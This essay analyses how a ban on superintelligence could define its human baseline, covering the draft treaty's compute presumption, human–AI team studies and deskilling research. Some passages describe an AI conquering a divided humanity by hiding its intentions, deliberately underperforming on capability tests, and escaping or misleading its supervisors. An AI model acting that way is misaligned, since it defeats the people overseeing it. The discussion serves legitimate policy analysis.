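Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, described superintelligence in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), as AI that is better at every cognitive task than any human, "likely every human combined". He later said that it would probably give whoever controlled it a "decisive advantage over all other actors in the world". Bourgon treats this advantage in conflict as a consequence of the AI's superior performance.

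Other campaigners put more weight on conflict. ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* warns that nobody knows how to control "AI vastly more powerful than us". Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour discussed *The Compendium*, which they wrote, on a 2025 podcast. The podcast's description uses the phrase "intelligence domination" to mean that AI could subordinate humanity much as people dominate less intelligent species. MIRI's overview of AI risk covers both kinds of superiority, describing superintelligence as surpassing humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones".

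In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares instead compare superintelligence with individuals, defining it as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning. Humanity as a whole appears only in their conclusion that such a mind, if built with anything like current techniques, would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by their colleagues at MIRI, makes that danger part of the definition, so a system counts as superintelligent if it could destroy humanity.

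### Humanity's combined output

A baseline of humanity's combined output is close to useless in court. Eight billion people can't all sit a test, and much of their intellectual work, such as teaching a child to read, is never scored. Pooling everyone's answers doesn't help, because if examiners set only questions that somebody can answer, humanity automatically scores 100%.

Testers would have to set problems that nobody has solved but whose solutions people can check. Even then, solving one might show very little. Mathematicians tried from 1852 to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and in 1976 two of them succeeded by having a computer work through nearly 2,000 cases. The computer did something that humanity had failed to do for over a century, yet nobody would call it superior to humanity. A court would need hundreds of such problems from every field, and most fields, such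 as tax law, don't even have an agreed list of unsolved problems.

The baseline is also a poor measure of how dangerous a system is, as the system in the three data centres shows. The serious argument for using humanity as the baseline is about conflict.

### The argument from loss of control

The argument for using humanity as a whole as the baseline is that a ban on superintelligence exists to prevent people from permanently losing control of AI, and they lose it permanently only when a system can overcome everyone's combined resistance. Until then, somebody can still stop it. Any lower baseline would therefore ban systems that people could still control.

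The first step is true of Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft treaty. They list mass unemployment, AI-assisted bioweapons and police-state surveillance among the dangers of advanced AI, but think humanity would probably survive these. Their main concern is AI that could "permanently disempower humanity". Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, gives a similar reason in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty.

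Not every supporter of a ban has that reason, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, lists takeover by whoever controls a superintelligence as a separate risk from takeover by the AI itself. The treaty's definition covers part of this risk because it depends only on what a system could do, so an obedient system that could destroy humanity on its owner's orders would count. The definition would not cover a system that could only help a president abolish elections in one country, which some voters might fear more.

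The second step is weaker, because people can lose control without losing a fight. Keep The Future Human warns that we will "lose (or cede) control" to AI. Suppose governments let AI systems run power grids, payments and hospitals, and after twenty years few people remember how to do the work. Switching the systems off would kill thousands, so no government does it. The systems have not defeated anyone and perhaps never could have, so a ban based on who would win a conflict might never have applied to them.

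### Winning against a divided humanity

The second step also assumes that people would resist together. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 post that draws on historical analogies, argues that whoever first gains a decisive edge can make choices that everyone else "cannot meaningfully contest". Bourgon's own analogy is the arrival of Europeans with guns among people who had never seen one.

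Weapons seem to have been only one reason Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico. He landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Most of the army that took the Aztec capital two years later came from Tlaxcala and other local peoples, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. Together, the peoples of central Mexico were much stronger than Cortés, and they could almost certainly have destroyed his expedition if they had united against him at the start.

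Suppose humanity has a total strength of 100, divided equally among ten blocs, and an AI system has a strength of 11. United, the blocs are about nine times as strong as the system. But if the system fights them one at a time, loses nothing, and takes over the strength of each bloc it beats, it has a strength of 21 after the first victory and 101 after the ninth. In this model, a system only needs to be stronger than the strongest bloc to defeat all of humanity.

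Conquest is rarely so easy in practice, because each victory drains the conqueror's resources and frightens neighbouring countries. Napoleon and Hitler each overran several countries before a coalition defeated them. An AI system weaker than humanity as a whole would therefore have to hide its intentions or win before others reacted. Both seem achievable for a system good at strategy, persuasion and manipulation, skills that Bourgon expects a superintelligence to have.

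The wording of a humanity baseline therefore affects which systems it covers. A ban on AI "more powerful than all of humanity combined" would exempt the system with a strength of 11, but the draft treaty's definition would include it, because the test is whether the system could succeed against people as divided as they are now.

"Destruction" is a less suitable word. To destroy humanity, a system would have to reach submarine crews and families on remote islands, but it could rule humanity without reaching them. A developer could argue that its system was lawful because it might take over the world but would leave survivors. "Permanently disempower", which Scher and colleagues use elsewhere to describe the danger, would cover that case.

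The third step has the same timing problem as the top-expert baseline. A system that can't yet defeat humanity might be able to build one that can, so a ban covering only systems able to defeat humanity would apply too late to stop the earlier system from building one.

### A test that nobody can run

The main objection to this baseline comes from a lawyer's 2025 post, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. If a law prohibits whatever leads to human extinction, nobody can prove a breach beforehand, and "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it". Other laws can be enforced before any harm occurs. European regulators can fine a company for weak data security even if nobody has stolen any data, and in the United States it is an offence to export restricted software without a licence, whatever the exporter intended.

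The lawyer accepts that courts handle vague terms all the time, as when they distinguish murder from manslaughter. But society survives when a court gets a murder case wrong. Companies also exploit vagueness. The lawyer compares a vague AGI ban to tax law, where multinationals stay within the rules and still avoid perhaps 80% of what the rules were meant to achieve.

The draft treaty's definition covers AI that *could* destroy humanity, and courts often rule on what a thing could do. Taken literally, the objection would apply to all of those rulings. A prosecutor doesn't have to blow up an aircraft to prove that a bomb would have brought one down. But the prosecutor's expert has seen similar bombs explode on a test range, whereas nobody has seen an AI system defeat humanity, and no exercise could come close to simulating it. Expert witnesses would have to extrapolate from tests of much smaller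 abilities, and a system able to outwit humanity might also be able to do badly on those tests on purpose.

Developers would be no better off. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained, so a company that wanted to obey the law could discover a violation only by building the forbidden system.

The lawyer proposes copying nuclear treaties, which rely on quantities that inspectors can measure, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. For AI, the post suggests thresholds based on abilities, such as whether a system can copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. Scher and colleagues say they too would prefer limits based on ability. But examiners can measure an ability only in a system that already exists, and Scher and colleagues want to prevent a dangerous system from existing.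 Their draft allows for testing a model partway through its training, which would help, but a test can miss an ability or come just after it has appeared.

### Presuming the aim

The draft treaty still defines superintelligence by outcome but changes what has to be proved. If a developer trains AI without authorisation and exceeds set limits on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the treaty's members must assume that the developer was aiming at superintelligence.

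| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft | Does the presumption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | no approval needed | no |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run | yes, if nobody approved it |
| Above 10^24 | prohibited, apart from special exemptions | yes, unless exempt |

Suppose a company secretly trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations. Under the definition alone, its accusers would have to show that the model could destroy humanity. With the presumption, they need to show only that the run exceeded 10^24 operations and that nobody authorised it. Electricity bills and chip records might be enough. The company could also have known in advance that the presumption would apply, because developers can estimate the size of a training run before starting.

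The draft also makes secret runs difficult. It prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so even at full speed they would take two years to perform 10^24 operations.

The lawyer warned in the post that policymakers left to themselves would choose a crude measure like this, and that companies would find ways around it. In the replies, though, the lawyer granted that a limit on chips is "at least tractable", unlike a ban on extinction-risk AI.

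However, the presumption will often be false. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the limit, and people have used it since early 2025 without any loss of control. A company that trained a similar model to answer customers' questions would not be aiming at superintelligence in any ordinary sense. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows where the danger begins and that training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10^24 operations would achieve in three years what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today.

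Governments can tolerate a false presumption between themselves because they can settle the matter by inspection. It would be much harder to defend in a criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of what they do. An American statute that required jurors to presume that a developer aimed to build superintelligence would probably fail for the same reason. Congress could avoid the problem by making the unauthorised training run itself a crime, whatever the developer's aim. The draft already obliges its members to ban such runs.

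### What is left for the human baseline

Under the presumption, the human baseline no longer decides most cases. If negotiators replaced "the destruction of humanity" with "outperforming the best human experts", the company with the secret training run would be in the same position.

The baseline still matters to the officials who set the limits. The draft lets them change the thresholds and exempt work they judge safe, such as training for self-driving cars or medical technology, and to judge that they need an idea of what they are trying to prevent. They could easily exempt a very large model that only reads scans if the danger is a system that could defeat humanity, but if the danger is a system that surpasses the best specialists, that model is a step towards it.

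The baseline matters most where the presumption doesn't apply. Suppose a researcher discovers a way to train an extremely capable system with only 10^21 operations. The training run is within the limits, so a government that wanted to stop it would have to show that the resulting system could destroy humanity, and the lawyer's objection would apply in full. Scher and colleagues anticipate this and add a ban on research that advances towards superintelligence, including research into new training methods. But inspectors would still need the definition to decide which research leads towards superintelligence and which leads only to better software.

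## Should the humans be allowed to use AI?

Letting the people in the comparison use AI raises any human baseline, whether those people are median adults, top specialists or a company's staff. The proposed bans don't specify which tools these people may use. There are many levels of help, so a yes or no would not settle the question. The table shows these levels for a doctor diagnosing a patient.

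| What the person may use | Example | Problem for a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | memory alone | few professionals work this way |
| Books and search | textbooks, medical websites | search engines may include AI answers |
| Ordinary software | a calculator for heart-attack risk | the border with AI is unclear |
| Older AI | a chatbot from several years ago | the law must name a version or a date |
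| Current AI | a rival company's newest model | the threshold rises with each release |
| The system under test | the system's own diagnosis | the system can never exceed the baseline |

An unaided doctor may use books, a search engine and ordinary software. But some search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so a doctor who looks up a symptom might see one without asking for it. Forbidding "artificial intelligence" during the test wouldn't solve this, because the broad federal definition of that term probably covers the search engine too.

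### Why the system under test has to be off limits

Suppose examiners let the median adult in the earlier example use the system being tested. The adult could submit the system's answers and go from 20 tasks to 70, matching the system, then reach 71 by correcting one mistake. The adult could also copy the answers of any other system, so a ban on AI that "exceeds" this baseline would never apply, even to a system that could outwit every government on Earth.

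Speed is a partial exception. Copying an answer takes a few seconds, which hardly matters for a contract but could matter a great deal when defending a computer network. A law that counted speed could therefore still cover some systems, but only for work where a few seconds matter.

Excluding only the system under test leaves a similar problem. If a rival company sells a system that completes 68 tasks, an adult using it can complete at least 68, and the first system's lead shrinks from 50 tasks to at most two. If the legal definition requires a lead of ten, neither system would meet it as long as the two performed similarly, so both companies could build dangerous systems that the law doesn't cover.

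The law could measure what people actually achieve with a system instead of the best they could achieve, but the result would then depend on how much they trust the system. Real people don't copy every answer, and experiments show that they often overrule a system when it is right.

### When a person makes a better machine worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

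The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. The second figure is the relevant one here because a ban on superintelligence is about AI that is better than people.

One set of experiments shows both outcomes. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's, while people who are poor at it don't and so reject some of its correct answers.

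Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and in most of them people chose from a fixed set of options. The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Still, the two sets of studies gave the same pattern, and they are almost entirely separate.

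People might do better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. Human–AI pairs did somewhat better in studies where participants found out how their decisions had turned out. A baseline drawn from experienced users might therefore be higher than one drawn from first-time users.

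There is also direct evidence that a person working with an AI can beat the AI alone, even when the AI is the stronger of the two. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, people were right 55.5% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 71% of the time, but people who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either. Even a model that scored 39% alone raised people's performance. Riedl and Weidmann think the conversation helped, since people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone.

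GPT-4o got 29% of the questions wrong, which left its partners plenty to correct. A better system leaves less. Suppose a system is right with probability *a*. Its partner overrules a right answer with probability *r*, and replaces a wrong answer with the right one with probability *c*. The pair is right with probability *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, which is higher than *a* only if

*c* / *r* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

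For a system that is right 71% of the time, the partner must be about 2.4 times as likely to correct a mistake as to spoil a right answer. At 95% the ratio is 19, and at 99% it is 99. If the partner spoils even 5% of the right answers of a system that is 99% accurate, correcting every mistake would not make up for the loss. So GPT-4o's success with human partners is weak evidence about pairs that include a superintelligence.

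### Doctors with a language model

Medicine has some of the most careful trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 50 American doctors into two groups. Both groups could use their normal search engines and reference works, and one group could also use GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Graders, who didn't know which group a doctor was in, gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

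The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial doesn't show why the doctors gained so little. Goh and colleagues point out that the wording of a request affects a model's answer, and they had refined their own wording for the test of GPT-4 alone.

A later trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), used a newer model, GPT-5, and recorded what doctors did with its advice. The 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult kidney cases. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could change their answers. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

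| What the doctors did | Correct | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Worked without AI | 37.2% | 39.9 points |
| Saw GPT-5's suggestion and used their own judgment | 57.5% | 19.6 points |
| Copied every suggestion (hypothetical) | 77.1% | none |

Every row uses the same model and the same cases. If a law required a 30-point lead, GPT-5 would meet the requirement against doctors without AI but not against doctors who had seen its suggestions.

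The doctors did worse than GPT-5 mainly because they turned down good advice. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctors corrected only 85 of these answers. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a bad suggestion.

Better design can narrow the gap. *From Tool to Teammate*, another randomised trial, tested a version of GPT-4 adapted to work with doctors. Bentegeac and colleagues report that doctors scored 82% or 85% with it, depending on how they worked with it, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

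Given these results, a law that measures real pairs would give developers a reason to make their systems more persuasive. People who accept every answer score exactly as well as the system does, so a developer could raise the baseline by making its system more persuasive. This would give the developer a defence against the ban, even though a system that people never question is probably more dangerous than one they often overrule.

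### Microsoft's doctors without books

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) took the opposite approach and removed nearly all the humans' tools. They turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a test. The contestant starts with a short description of the patient and must then ask questions, order tests and decide when to give a diagnosis.

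Twenty-one British and American doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, attempted the 56 most recent cases. They could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. They were right 20% of the time, and the best of them reached 41%. Microsoft's system, in which one model plays a panel of five doctors, scored 80%, or 85.5% in its most accurate form. Microsoft AI announced the results in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, which gave the system's success rate as more than four times that of experienced physicians.

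Doctors don't work like this. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that real doctors can consult colleagues, textbooks and even language models, and that generalists would refer many such cases to specialists. But they had good reason to forbid searching, because the journal's cases are online and a doctor could have found the answer by searching for the patient's symptoms. That would have defeated the test, much as letting the doctor copy the AI would. Goh and colleagues avoided the problem by using unpublished cases, so every doctor in their trial could search freely.

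An updated version of Microsoft's study, published in Science in October 2026, shows how much the ban on reference materials lowered doctors' scores. Doctors got 22% of the cases right without them and 36% with textbooks and internet search, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report. The AI got 83%. Books and search cut its lead from 61 points to 47, a large change that still left most of the gap.

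The comparison still left out the people who would normally handle such cases. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and that the doctors were not specialists working together. A court could conclude from the study that the system far surpasses a generalist with a textbook, but not that it surpasses a hospital or a generalist with a current chatbot.

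### What happened to human–computer chess teams

Chess players began teaming up with stronger machines before doctors did. Between 2005 and 2008, "freestyle" tournaments let people use computers however they liked during a game, and the human-computer teams became known as centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* describes them as better than the best humans and the best machines alone, even though the programs were already superhuman. Players reported learning where their judgment was better than the program's.

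Two American amateurs using three computers won the 2005 chess tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Riedl and Weidmann likewise found that the people who did best alone were not always the best with AI. A drafter who wants the baseline to be a top expert with AI assistance therefore can't simply give a chatbot to the best unaided specialist, because someone else may do better with it.

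The centaurs' advantage over machines was less clear than the tournaments suggested. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 performances by centaurs and about as many by computers from the same years. Centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places in a ranking by how often they chose the same move as Stockfish, but they did slightly worse than the computers in a ranking by the average size of their mistakes.

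Chess programs have improved so much since then that a person can now seldom add anything to their choice of move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days for each move, nearly every game ends in a draw, partly because nobody can win against perfect play. Medicine and law have no such limit on performance, and a person may have information about a patient or client that the machine lacks. But chess shows that a real human contribution can shrink to almost nothing within a couple of decades. If the same happens in other fields, an AI-assisted human will perform like the AI, and comparing the two will reveal very little about either.

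### The people who would have to stop it

The case for an unaided baseline is that it isolates what the machine can do. If examiners compare GPT-5 with doctors who have no AI, the difference doesn't depend on how well the doctors write prompts or how much they trust the answers. The baseline is also fairly stable, because it doesn't jump whenever a company releases a new model. It can still drift, since people who rely on AI every day may become less skilled at working without it.

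Supporters of an AI-assisted baseline can reply that the police and intelligence services would use their own AI tools to try to stop a system that escaped its developer. A hacking system might easily beat a security team working without AI but lose to the same team equipped with good defensive AI tools. If the law used the unaided team as its baseline, it would classify that system as superintelligent even though the authorities could control it.

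That is a serious argument where the ban depends on whether a system could overpower people, as in the British bill. But if the defenders' AI came from the same developer as the escaped system, or was a copy of it, it might share that system's blind spots or even help it. A realistic test would have to exclude such copies and establish which independent tools the defenders could rely on.

The argument also applies to people who supervise AI, but ordinary accuracy scores are a poor guide to how well they supervise. Suppose a system gets 95 of 100 cases right. One supervisor accepts every answer, so the pair scores 95. Another catches all five mistakes but wrongly overrules ten correct answers, so the pair scores 90. If the system's mistakes could kill someone, the second supervisor is the better safeguard despite the lower score.

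Supervisors often don't catch the AI's mistakes. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an experiment with 1,621 people. Some worked alone, and others received advice from an AI but could not question it. On every item where the AI was wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that bad advice from a model misled even doctors trained to use AI. The AI wasn't trying to deceive anyone in either case. A system trying to escape supervision might do much more harm to its supervisors' judgment, so these experiments probably overstate how well people would resist one.

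Some critics reject the whole comparison, arguing that an AI system's superiority lies in its equipment rather than its intelligence. The system has faster hardware and more memory than a person, and it can run many copies of itself, but it may reason in much the same way. They say a fair test would give people equivalent equipment, and that much of the system's apparent superiority would then disappear.

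The Microsoft study gives the argument some support, since textbooks and a search engine raised the doctors' score by 14 points. This is a good reason to let people use the same books, databases and ordinary software as the system. But people can't read a thousand pages in a minute unless an AI does the reading for them. If that AI is as good as the system under test, the baseline becomes circular again.

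The distinction matters even less to a law meant to prevent loss of control. A system that could break into a country's power grid would be just as dangerous if it succeeded because of fast chips. Legislators could consider "superintelligence" a misleading name for such a system and still have good reason to ban it.

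## How are people's abilities changing as they use AI?

A law can bar the people in the comparison from using AI during the test, but they may already have used it for years. That experience can teach them new skills or let old ones fade, and it changes how much they get done with AI. There may also be few people left who still work without AI.

### What people report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that scientists believe AI saves them just under seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. The survey covered 637 researchers in the US and UK, according to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. A scientist who now does 40 hours' work in 33, and spends the other seven on research at the same pace, gets about a fifth more done.

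The extra work does not automatically produce more discoveries. Nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble. They also spent a lot of time checking what the AI produced. Most of the researchers behind the study work for Google or Google DeepMind, which have an interest in its findings.

Technical workers reported even larger gains in a survey by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The median respondent, out of 349, said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more *value* they produced, the median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though it adds little to the project.

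METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to replace them. This is close to what a drafter would want to know, but people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR's staff, who knew about earlier research on people overestimating AI's help, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may also include too many AI enthusiasts.

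### What researchers measure

The earlier research was METR's own trial with 16 programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

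The programmers logged these times themselves, so the trial still relied partly on self-reports. But noting the hours spent on a task is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken without AI. The result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who already knew their projects very well, so the AI had less to add. The programmers could still use search engines in the "no AI" condition, so it was not entirely free of AI.

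METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers from the first trial and 4% less for new participants. The confidence intervals for the change in time (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%) both included zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because programmers left out many of the tasks that suited AI best.

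The newest trial found a bigger effect, but everyone in it used AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot suggests that AI-assisted performance on this task is rising quickly, but it can't show how much better either group did than people working without AI would have.

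*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found almost no difference between models in ordinary work. In June 2026 an American export order cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. Hua tracked the work of 297 of these users on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and propose changes to it. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed changes accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

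That measure left little room for improvement, because projects had accepted about 93% of the users' changes within a week even before Fable 5 came out. In a sample that Hua checked, the programmers had approved 95% of the changes themselves. The measure also gives a small correction the same weight as a month's work. Fable 5 could therefore have made people much faster at difficult jobs without affecting Hua's figures. But the study is a good reason not to assume that a better model raises human output as much as its test scores suggest.

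Companies may gain less from AI than their individual staff do. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive at writing code, but the firms' output of finished software did not rise to match. After firms adopted AI agents, colleagues took longer to review new code and sent more of it back for changes.

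Suppose a piece of software takes 50 hours to write and 50 to review. AI halves the writing time, but the code needs more checking, so review takes 60 hours. The total falls from 100 hours to 85, so the firm produces about 18% more in the same time, even though its programmers write code twice as fast. AI may therefore raise a company baseline much less than an individual programmer baseline.

### Go players after AlphaGo

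None of these studies shows what people can do once the AI is taken away. The game of Go provides the best evidence that AI can improve unaided skill. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Within a few years professionals were training with programs at least as strong, though they still had to play their matches without AI.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a modern Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program preferred. The smaller the difference, the better they rated the player's move. Players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that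 nobody had tried before, and these new moves were better than earlier new moves had been.

The study has no comparison group, since every professional could learn from the programs at about the same time, so a stronger generation of players or better online training might explain part of the improvement. The scoring also rewards players for copying the program. Copying does help in a match, because the program's moves are better, but a player can memorise an opening without understanding it. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues examined 749,190 professional moves and found the largest improvement early in the game, where memorised moves help most.

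For a statute, it may not matter whether players understood the moves or memorised them. A top-expert baseline for Go would be higher in 2021 than in 2015, even if the law banned computers from the test in both years. Defining an unaided human as someone working without AI does not address what that person learned from AI beforehand.

### Doctors after working with AI

The best-known evidence of a loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

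The study, as Sánchez summarises it, compared 1,443 examinations performed without AI by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points was 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

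Other explanations are possible. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and Sánchez notes that the season or a longer trend could also have affected the result. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

A Norwegian trial later tested the same idea and found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

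| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. They seem to have kept part of the gain afterwards, but the retained gain almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Three doctors with below-average detection rates did few examinations in the last stage, which raised the group's overall rate. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage.

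The Norwegian trial does not directly replicate the Polish study, which counted adenomas rather than polyps by size. The trial also had too few examinations to rule out a serious loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the low end of that interval, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. Since AI did not help these doctors find more polyps, they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

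The way people use AI may explain why Go players improved and the Polish doctors apparently got worse. A Go player trains with a program but competes without it, and so has to rely on what they have learned. An endoscopist who has AI during the examination can leave some of the looking to it. If that is right, the unaided baseline will rise in fields where people study with AI and fall in fields where they delegate to it. But two medical studies and research on one board game are not much evidence for a general rule.

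### Who still works without AI?

Even if people keep their unaided skills, researchers may struggle to find people willing to demonstrate them. METR's second trial had this problem. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said working without AI was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks that the trial assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

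Researchers can greatly underestimate the difference between an AI-assisted human and an unaided one if participants hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a programmer has three tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9 with it, and a fourth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 50 hours to 29, a saving of 42%. But if the programmer keeps the fourth task out of the trial, the researchers see a fall from 30 hours to 27 and report a saving of 10%.

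METR has considered shorter experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks as ways around the problem. Its November pilot used a fixed task, but it compared people using a new model with people using a slightly older one. Hua's comparison group also used slightly older AI. In both studies, the comparison group would once have been people working without AI.

Researchers can recruit experts to work unaided. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 for TasteVal in 2026, although each human attempt cost over $9,000. Researchers often get examples of human performance from crowd workers, who do short tasks online for small payments. It is harder to know whether these workers are unaided, because researchers cannot watch them.

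For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 crowd workers to summarise medical research. They looked for signs of machine-written text and recorded keystrokes to detect pasting, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A later study by the same researchers and others put the share at about 30% on a similar task. Asking people not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste roughly halved that figure. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero found that 34% of online participants in their study admitted using AI to answer open-ended survey questions. These estimates are a few years old, and AI agents can now complete whole online tasks by themselves, so the share may well be higher today.

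Hidden AI use on this scale would make a median-human baseline too high. Suppose examiners test 300 adults online, and 100 of them secretly use a chatbot and outscore everyone else. The median is then the score of the person 150th from the bottom, who did better than about three-quarters of the 200 people who didn't use a chatbot. The examiners would therefore record a 75th-percentile performance as the median. If some of the 100 had used the system under test, the examiners would also be comparing that system partly with itself.

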